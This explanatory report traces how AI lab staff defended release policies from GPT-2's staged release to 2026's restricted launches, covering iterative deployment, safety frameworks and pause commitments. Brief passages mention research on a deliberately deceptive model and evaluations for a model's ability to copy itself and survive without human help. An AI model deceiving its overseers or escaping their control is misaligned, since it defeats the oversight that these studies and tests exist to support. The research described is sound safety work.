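# How AI lab staff have defended their companies' release policies in public

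## What did the three labs say about releasing AI, and who said it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable AI models. All three say such models could do great harm, but they still release them to the public. Each has published a general rationale, or release doctrine, for when and how it makes models available. Since 2019, their researchers and executives have defended these doctrines in essays, on podcasts and before legislators.

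Google DeepMind is Google's AI research division. Vox reported in a July 2023 profile that Anthropic's seven co-founders all worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic in 2021. A few people therefore helped shape OpenAI's approach and later Anthropic's.

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. A company can release a model by publishing the weights, after which anybody can copy, run and alter it and nobody can take it back. The company can also keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests), which lets it watch for misuse, ban users and switch the model off. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, distinguishes open from closed deployment in this way and argues that a company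 can responsibly move much faster with closed deployment because it has better options when something goes wrong.

### Three doctrines

Staged release means making a model available in steps, by model size or by group of users, with a check between steps. The term comes from a May 2019 update to *Better language models and their implications*, the February 2019 post in which OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but held back the full version. OpenAI published larger and larger versions, the first about 8% of the full size and the next roughly a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, OpenAI still left room to change its plan for the largest model if partners' findings or malicious use gave it reason to.

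Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successive systems so that the company and society can learn from each one before the next is released. The phrase seems to have first appeared in September 2022, in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, which announced that anyone could sign up for the company's image generator. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported OpenAI's explanation the same day.

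OpenAI followed this practice before it had a name, and began giving outside developers access to its models through an API in June 2020. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published in March, eight OpenAI staff members described "continuous iteration": analysing the risks beforehand, starting with few users, running pilots of new uses, monitoring, and reviewing incidents afterwards. Two months later, in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) justified admitting up to 1,000 new users a week on the grounds that OpenAI needed to learn from real-world use.

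OpenAI published a fuller official statement in 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which gave three reasons for the principle: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits of AI. This reasoning depends on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will come as one point in a continuous series of systems, so that developers can learn from each system about the next. If AGI came as a sudden jump, OpenAI wrote, the only option would be to practise on today's systems with caution out of proportion to their power, which is how the company says it treated GPT-2.

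The two policies overlap, since OpenAI also meant to study the effects of each GPT-2 release. But in 2019 the company's default was to hold a model back until it felt reassured, and by 2022 its default was to release models, with limits on who could use them and how, partly to find out what would happen.

"Race to the top" is Anthropic's claim that a commercially successful, careful lab can lead rivals to compete on safety. Anthropic used the phrase in September 2023, when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It hoped that if other leading labs adopted the policy as a standard, competition would push companies toward solving safety problems. The phrase does not appear in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that March, though it is sometimes credited to it. In March, the company announced a plan for "externally legible commitments" to develop models past a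 certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since broadened the term to cover the company's whole reason for existing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses hiring to explain how this works. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The term therefore has a narrow use, as a hope about one written policy, and a broad use, as a case for founding Anthropic at all. A staff member could easily accept the narrow use but have doubts about the broad one.

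Google DeepMind never had a slogan that caught on in the same way. It says it releases models after testing them against a written safety framework. The other two companies also have such frameworks.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

A safety framework is a lab's written policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and both have since revised them. Anthropic (2026) counts these two frameworks as a success of its own example and says they came "within a few months" of its own policy, which describes OpenAI's timing better than Google DeepMind's.

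The reasoning is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the lab must have certain protections in place. In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The scheme covered only catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. An ASL-2 model might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably for anyone to use. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds half the time on a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

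Each level carries two sets of safeguards because Anthropic distinguished two sources of danger. Some harm comes from people using a model, so at ASL-3 the company required misuse controls for outside and internal users, and required experts to first try hard to draw catastrophic behaviour out of the model. Harm can also come from a model's existence, for instance if someone steals the weights, so the company required stronger security. This second danger arises before any release, so the policy also covered training.

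A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. In 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress outran its ability to comply. The promise bound only Anthropic, which also ran the evaluations that would trigger a pause. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees held no shares in the company and would eventually elect most of its directors.

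A person could therefore defend a pause commitment and oppose a general halt to AI development without contradicting themselves. Pacing is another position, which calls for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei argued for pacing in 2026 but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Executives, researchers and policy staff

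How much we can learn from a defence of a release policy depends on who makes it. Executives write, or at least approve, the policies they defend. Amodei sat on Anthropic's board in 2023, the year it approved the Responsible Scaling Policy, so when he defends that policy he is defending his own decision.

Researchers mostly defend release policies that other people set. When Vox visited Anthropic, Evan Hubinger was a research scientist there, building a deliberately deceptive model to see whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Such work requires access to a powerful model, so a researcher like him has a professional stake in the company's decision to build one, even if he didn't make it.

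Policy staff work out the company's position and present it to governments, journalists and other researchers. Their defences are the hardest to interpret, because these staff are paid to present the official view well.

Convergence means that a person's dated statements move over time toward their employer's official framing, meaning the reasons the lab gives in documents published in its own name. Executives cannot converge in this sense because the official framing is already theirs, and if a chief executive changes their mind, the documents will probably change too. Agreement between an executive and the documents is therefore evidence of who wrote the documents, but very little evidence of influence. A researcher or policy adviser usually arrives with views formed elsewhere, and the company's documents exist independently of them, so their statements can move closer to the official framing,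 stay as far from it, or move further away.

These categories overlap in practice. The seven names on the February 2019 GPT-2 post include Alec Radford, a researcher; Jack Clark, who then ran OpenAI's policy work; and Amodei, one of its research leaders. The eight names on the March 2022 post include Miles Brundage, who worked on policy, and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend). So policy staff and researchers sometimes draft the text they later defend. People also change category. Clark left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and so became one of the people responsible for its doctrine.

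A speaker's category depends on their role in a particular policy at a particular date, since the same person can help create one policy and inherit another. A post in the company's name counts as official framing, whoever signed it. Evidence of an individual's view has to come from something they said for themselves, such as a personal essay, an interview or an answer to a legislator's question.

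### A test for convergence

To say that someone's views converged with their lab's, one needs dated statements that person made before joining, while working there, when the policy changed and, if any exist, after leaving.

What a staff member said before joining is the statement most often missing, and the other evidence is weak without it. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of a responsible practice the company was known for. Such people already agree with the official framing on their first day, so their agreement three years later doesn't show that their views changed, however closely their words match the company's.

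Comparing an employee's statements with company policy is most useful when the policy changes, because the official framing shifts on a known date and the employee either shifts with it or does not. Anthropic numbers the versions of its policy and keeps a public log of changes, which makes the comparison fairly easy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it kept that description in the May 2025 edition. In February 2026, version 3.0 separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. If an employee defended the policy in both 2025 and 2026, readers can compare each statement with the version in force that day.

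If an employee rejected the new reasons and adopted them only after the company published them, the employee seems to have converged on the company's position. But an employee who was already giving those reasons a year before may have influenced the document. Official texts have sources too, and Anthropic's first RSP drew on a framework that the company credited to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an outside group that tested models for dangerous abilities.

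The facts may also have changed in a way everyone noticed. In March 2022, OpenAI's staff reported that they had prepared mainly for misuse such as political disinformation, and that the misuse they then saw included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A colleague who grew more favourable to deployment after seeing this may have learned something from it. It helps to ask whether the person cites such evidence, and whether people outside the company changed their views in the same way.

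Statements that staff make after leaving a lab carry some extra weight, because the speaker no longer answers to the employer. But a former employee may still own shares in the lab, or may have joined a competitor with its own release policy to defend.

Even a complete set of public statements cannot show what lab staff privately believed. It contains only what they were willing to say to an audience, possibly after a colleague in communications had read the draft. People who disagreed and kept quiet don't appear in it, so there was probably more disagreement within the labs than the public record shows. Someone may also make the same statement out of loyalty as after a sincere change of mind. Convergence here therefore means that people's statements became more alike, whether or not their beliefs did.

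### Policies and main revisions, 2019 to November 2026

| Date | Lab | Policy or revision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Announces GPT-2 and publishes only a small version |
| May 2019 | OpenAI | Names "staged release" and publishes a larger version |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | Begins giving outside developers access to models through an API |
| March 2022 | OpenAI | Describes its approach as "continuous iteration" |
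| September 2022 | OpenAI | Uses the phrase "iterative deployment" |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP version 1.0, with a pause commitment |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP version 2.0 |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Sets out "the principle of iterative deployment" |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP version 2.2 |
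| February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP version 3.0, with public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP version 3.2, with more power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | RSP version 3.4 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei publishes a three-step plan for pacing; the company commits to the first step, embedded outside evaluators |
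| November 2026 | Anthropic | Amodei proposes five principles for legislation and lists voluntary first steps by the company |

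## Why did OpenAI release GPT-2 in stages, and why did the practice return?

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019 because its staff feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text cheaply and in bulk. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a sentence or two in the same style for a page or more, though not reliably. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The company foresaw people using the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam.

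OpenAI said that some other researchers could already reproduce GPT-2, but that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before.

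### Four sizes in nine months

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of what OpenAI did next. OpenAI published the report in August 2019 and an updated version in November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
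| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template for sharing agreements |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The date of the last release comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).)

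Larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI's staff assumed smaller ones were less dangerous and used findings from them to decide about releasing the next. When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the first version but much lower than for the full model. It also thought many other groups could already train a similar model.

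In May, OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners. The four partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Under the standard agreement, partners could not use the model commercially or pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

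### What OpenAI checked between stages

OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning probably created some of the interest that worried the company.

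This kind of monitoring mostly catches amateurs. The report acknowledged that monitoring could not show what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Its finding of minimal misuse therefore applies mainly to people who discuss their plans in public.

To test what a determined extremist could do, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, training separate versions further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. Each version produced propaganda that mostly kept to its own ideology. OpenAI reported this when it released the full model in November, so it knew that misuse was possible, but it had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model.

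Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In their first experiments, a person picked the best samples. In one group, 72% of readers judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the August post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

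In the follow-up, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, this time without a human editor. Every story started from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said the small gap made it more inclined to release the full model.

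That was the right comparison for a staged release, because each step should be judged by how much the next model adds to what people can already do. But the result was weaker evidence than OpenAI's use of it suggests. Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become significant with more respondents. The full model's stories also got top marks on all three ratings from 19 of its 200 readers, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Someone producing propaganda would choose the best stories and discard the rest, so the average understates how useful the larger model would be to them.

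OpenAI had less success with detection. Its first detector distinguished GPT-2's writing from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for the largest model rose to 93% when it chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates. Fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews brought accuracy down to 76%, so a propagandist could evade the detector more often with a little extra training. By November, a stronger detector reached about 95% accuracy on the largest model.

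In August, however, OpenAI had written that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a social media platform, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human posts would flag 50,000 in every million. OpenAI agreed that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to work alone, but released the full model anyway. It studied detection between the stages but did not make the next stage depend on the results.

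Withholding the model was also becoming less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, decided against publishing his version after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released larger models, so further delay could protect very little, but OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

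### How staff defended the decision

Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell explained the decision on the day of the announcement in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. Brundage said that researchers had withheld models and code before, but that OpenAI had taken the new step of openly giving misuse as the reason, in the hope of establishing a norm among AI labs. He also said that a text generator could matter even if people wrote better than it did, because a trained model is easy to copy and can write at a speed and scale that humans cannot.

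Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that leads its press campaign with the fact that its mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. He thought the press wanted to write about such flaws but rarely got the chance, and he hoped that offering them the story would lead to a better discussion. Askell appealed to honesty, arguing that if OpenAI explained its intentions and reasoning, people who disagreed could at least see how it had reached the decision.

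Irene Solaiman, whom the report lists first in order of contribution, and her co-authors argued mainly that the nine months gave OpenAI time to analyse the risks, gave researchers a chance to work on countermeasures, and let the public get used to trusting text a little less. Dario Amodei signed the February post, which quoted OpenAI's 2018 charter. The charter said the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published, and the post treated GPT-2 as an early instance of this. Amodei was a research leader at OpenAI, so he was defending a decision close to his own work.

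Brundage seems to have held his view before he joined OpenAI. He was the lead author of an earlier paper on malicious uses of AI, which recommended that researchers let the risk of misuse influence their priorities and norms. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, noted that he now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the GPT-2 decision.

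### Hype and open science

According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers were critical of the staged release, while people in AI policy were largely positive. The policy people liked the attempt to develop publication norms, even if they did not think GPT-2 especially risky.

The critics' first charge was that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. A post copied by Zeus News lists some of the headlines, including one in the *Guardian* about a "robot apocalypse". The digital rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for giving a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research, rather than bringing journalists and outside experts together. Clark's lawn mower comparison only partly answers the charge. It shows that he wanted a better public discussion, but in making it he also conceded that OpenAI put the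 danger first on purpose.

His hope came partly true, though more among specialists than in the newspapers. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes a dinner in March at which the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and researchers together, discussed with OpenAI and others whether researchers should review work for risks before publishing it. A Lawfare article described the conversation as much needed, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold.

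The second charge was that OpenAI was harming open science, and some critics told it to rename itself "ClosedAI". AI researchers routinely share their models and code and expect others to do the same, Shevlane explains in an Oxford thesis that uses GPT-2 as a case study. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told *The Verge* that OpenAI's approach had "put academics at a big disadvantage" (reposted by The Lowdown Blog, 2019). Large models are expensive to train, so a university that can't afford one depends on companies to share theirs.

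Brundage and Askell faced Anandkumar and two other critics on a panel later that month, which became TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). OpenAI replied more substantially over the following months by releasing sample outputs from every model size, giving partners access, and finally releasing the whole model. The report also accepted that private sharing should not harm researchers with little computing power too much. Even so, a researcher who wanted to study the full model without signing OpenAI's agreement had to wait until November or find a copy built by someone else.

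Releasing GPT-2 might also have helped people detect text it had generated. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a similar text generator called GROVER, found that it was good at detecting its own output, and they argued for releasing large generators for that reason. OpenAI's tests partly contradicted this. A detector based on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, did better than one based on a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. Researchers could therefore build good detectors from samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May, without the model itself. This answers the argument about detection but not Anandkumar's complaint about dependence on rich companies.

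### The dispute of March 2025

Six years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI attributed its outsized caution over GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that AGI would arrive as a sudden jump. The post now says that OpenAI "initially" didn't release the model, but thezvi quoted a version without that word, so OpenAI seems to have added it later. Readers of the earlier version might not have known that OpenAI eventually released GPT-2.

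Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected on X. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it foreshadowed that policy. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. None of this, he said, depended on expecting a sudden AGI. He praised most of the post but feared that the part about GPT-2 set a burden of proof under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company held anything back. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

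The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. In the February post, OpenAI justified withholding the model by citing the misuse of generated text, and none of the dangers it listed requires AGI. The podcast interview from the same day is even stronger evidence, because in it Brundage criticised people who thought AI would be unimportant until it suddenly became enormously important, and said there was growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world". He was therefore already expressing the view that OpenAI later presented as its new understanding, six years before the dispute gave him any reason to.

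Studying a smaller model to learn about a larger one requires assuming that the two behave fairly similarly. If OpenAI's staff had expected dangerous abilities to appear without warning at some size, a reassuring result from the 774-million-parameter model would have been little evidence about the next one.

OpenAI's version is right that some of the caution in 2019 was practice for more powerful systems. The February post said the decision came at the "early beginnings" of concerns that would probably grow, and by November the company said publicly that it was finishing the staged release as a test case. But practicing for stronger models makes sense whether they arrive gradually or suddenly, so it isn't evidence that staff expected a sudden jump. Some people at OpenAI may well have expected one, but if so, they left that reason out of the public case.

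Brundage's "100%" is too strong, however, since OpenAI's default in 2019 was still to withhold. OpenAI also published GPT-2's weights at every stage, so it could refuse to publish the next size but could not take back the last one. thezvi defended the release as a way to test whether a model was harmless while still being able to turn it off, which describes a model on OpenAI's own servers, not GPT-2. Brundage's account fits the documents much better than OpenAI's does, provided one reads GPT-2 as a forerunner of iterative deployment and not as the same policy.

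Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. GPT-2 came fairly close to this, with four versions, each two to three times the size of the one before. Trager doubted that OpenAI's later systems would differ so little from their predecessors. If they differed more, the company would learn less from one release about the next.

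### Restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI had written in the 2025 post that a future model's risks might become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, and that the company might then limit the model to trusted users or deploy it only in constrained environments.

In 2026 all three labs initially restricted access to a new model. Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI started rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

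OpenAI had already given some users access before others. Its partners had the full GPT-2 months before the public did, and it later admitted users to DALL·E 2 in weekly batches. In 2026, the company returned to withholding an ability from most people because it was dangerous. OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

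As in 2019, OpenAI wanted to delay misuse while other people prepared, but it was now much more confident about the danger. In February 2019 its staff worried about fake news and spam but said they were unsure, and they later found little misuse. A 2026 essay on OpenAI's website states that AI systems present "clear new dangers" in computer security and calls for extreme caution. The essay does not defend any one release, but its author no longer describes caution as an experiment. This time OpenAI had also assigned the model to a danger level it had defined beforehand, which it never did with GPT-2.

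A company that gives users access to a model in stages can keep the weights to itself and cut off anyone who misuses the model. OpenAI said in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that it had cut off hackers who used its models to assist their operations. This protection lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods. Solaiman and colleagues had already warned that each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

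OpenAI also learns different things from the two approaches. Anyone could use the small GPT-2 model, including people with bad intentions, but OpenAI then had to guess how a larger one would differ. With Astra, the first users had the model OpenAI wanted to assess, but OpenAI had chosen those users. A bank's security team will probably find faults that OpenAI missed, but its behaviour is little guide to what a criminal would try. The 2023 paper estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. GPT-2's nine-month release allowed for some of that work, while the gap of days between giving Astra to the first organisations and to paying subscribers does not. The longer restriction on Astra's cyber capabilities leaves more time for it.

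When a lab restricts early access to a model, someone must also decide who gets it. OpenAI did not face this choice when it published a smaller GPT-2, because the file was available to everyone on the same day. If the lab picks the early users, it can favour its customers, and outside testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly to remove that fear. The proposal matters more for restricted access than it would have for GPT-2, because OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2 to everyone, while a lab that keeps a model on its own servers can make the last group of users wait indefinitely.

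## How did OpenAI staff argue for iterative deployment?

OpenAI's staff argued for iterative deployment in posts, essays and interviews between 2022 and 2026. Different people stressed different parts of the argument, which has four premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss many of the ways people use and misuse a model.
2. Early failures are small, and the company can repair them.
3. Society needs time to adapt to AI.
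4. Several gradual steps are safer than one large one.

If these claims are true, a lab that keeps its models private until it feels sure of them will learn too little from the weak ones and then surprise everyone with a strong one. In its March 2025 safety document, OpenAI concluded that if AI progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

### What laboratory tests miss

The best evidence comes from a March 2022 post by Miles Brundage, Jan Leike and six colleagues. OpenAI's staff had expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to generate long misleading articles, like those written by hand in earlier influence operations, so they capped the length of its output. A pilot study later found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the staff came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. They learned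 only by letting people use the model that their safeguard may have targeted the wrong risk.

OpenAI staff also found that academic tests were a poor guide to the misuse they saw. Some tests covered only gender bias about occupations, for example, and others grouped every kind of harm together as "toxicity". OpenAI began writing its own tests after seeing what users did.

This is good evidence that a lab learns from outside use, but weaker evidence for releasing a model to everyone. OpenAI piloted long text generation with a small number of customers, which a lab can do without a public release. Finding deliberate misuse probably takes more users. OpenAI had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, and few of them would have turned up in a group of hand-picked customers. The staff admitted that even with many users, their internal studies of the models' social impact often left them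 with more questions than answers.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, described another failed prediction in a September 2026 Stratechery interview, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI had paid about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and Brockman did not expect the public to love GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The company had misjudged demand rather than danger, but the case shows how little a company can learn from 200 paid testers about what the public will do.

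Brockman wanted to launch ChatGPT to get the servers and software working before OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model it had already trained. This reason had little to do with safety. In the 2025 document, OpenAI wrote that people who expected continuous progress saw ChatGPT's release as a chance to learn about AGI safety. The release may have offered that chance, but Brockman did not mention it as his aim.

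### Small failures and repairs

In 2020, OpenAI said that offering GPT-3 through an API felt "inherently safer" than publishing it, because it was hard to predict how people would use the model and the company could adjust access if an application proved harmful. OpenAI quoted this explanation in its March 2024 comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), along with its earlier statement that selling access helped pay for its research.

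Brundage, Leike and their colleagues wrote in 2022 that OpenAI tried to learn as much as it could at small scale before larger launches. They acknowledged that the company had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It had also regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project at first, and so had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. Staff did more filtering for later models, but this did not fix the model people were already using.

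OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (June 2022) advised developers to document known weaknesses, since in some cases no amount of prevention can rule out unintended harm. This reasoning supports a policy of monitoring for harms and repairing them, but only for harms that can still be repaired.

In the 2022 post, OpenAI staff also argued that safety and profit often go together. The company built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, as alignment research, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. But the staff warned that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, and that the company would then have to forgo immediate profits. More than four years later, a colleague resigned over this conflict between launching quickly and launching carefully.

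### Time to adapt

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the fullest case that society needs time to adjust to AI. In his February 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. He noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and thought that people should work out what they wanted from it while the stakes were relatively low.

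A release shows people what AI can do, but it may also leave them less time to prepare. thezvi argued that ChatGPT mattered mainly as a "starting gun" that set off a large increase in interest in AI and spending on it, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. If a release attracts money and competitors, the next, stronger model arrives sooner. Altman listed accelerating an unsafe race among the possible downsides of deployment, but he did not explain how OpenAI would tell whether a release had given society more time overall.

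By 2026, Brockman was making a narrower version of the argument, about computer security. He spoke of a "Defender's Window", a period in which companies can use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything as good. He thought defenders had lost some of this time because labs restricted access too tightly. The argument is easier to check than Altman's, because one can count the weaknesses that companies fix. But it holds only if defenders get the model before attackers do, so it supports restricted access better than release to everybody.

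### Small steps and one large one

Altman wrote that OpenAI had to keep releasing weaker systems and learning from them to "minimize" the situations in which people get only "one shot to get it right". He had written "avoid" instead of "minimize" in a draft he sent to Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous. Soares published much of the draft beside the final version in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

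Soares had objected that deploying weak systems does not help with the problems he expected, which people get only one attempt to solve. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize", allowing that some one-attempt situations might remain. Soares had the impression that Altman had reworded sentences to make room for more views, without engaging with the arguments enough to change his mind.

Sam Altman also wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come early and then improve slowly. They expected that an early arrival would make it easier for labs to coordinate and would leave less spare computing power that somebody could suddenly use to build a much stronger system.

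Soares doubted that frequent releases would smooth out the sharp changes he predicted, and this is probably the main point of dispute between him and Altman. A company's release schedule does not determine how much more capable each model is than the last, unless the company also limits how fast it trains stronger ones. Altman suggested that the most advanced labs might one day agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. But he also wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that he expected the final stages to go fast even if the transition began slowly. The gains in capability between models might therefore be largest when a mistake would do the most harm.

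Soares also pointed out that a lab can learn from a model without releasing it, by studying its internals. He thought that if capabilities stopped improving, researchers would have many years of alignment work to catch up on. Altman's final version adds a sentence to this passage saying that safety progress must increase relative to capability progress, but it does not address the point about learning without release.

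### Who added conditions

Brundage, Leike and their colleagues wrote in a footnote that they were explaining OpenAI's approach and did not mean that every developer should adopt it or that it would suit every possible AI system. Altman, Brockman and Mira Murati, later the chief technology officer, gave feedback on the post, so OpenAI's leaders knew this version of the argument before Altman published his own.

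Altman's condition was more important. He wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. After Soares told him that the draft of this sentence was too vague to understand, Altman added "around continuous deployment", which specifies what would change but not what would trigger the change.

In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI tied iterative deployment to its Preparedness Framework. It said it would not deploy a model with a "High" or "Critical" level of risk, or train a "Critical" one, unless its safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". Outsiders could at least compare this condition with what the company later did. In 2025, thezvi wrote that iterative deployment can be great only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop, and the framework was OpenAI's main attempt to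 do so.

OpenAI also reused official wording in its NTIA comment, quoting its own sentence from 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Brundage explained the deployment of each OpenAI model in a SuperDataScience podcast interview, *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*, and the episode notes repeat the company's published best practices. But he had helped write the March 2022 post, so the OpenAI position he agreed with in this period was partly his own.

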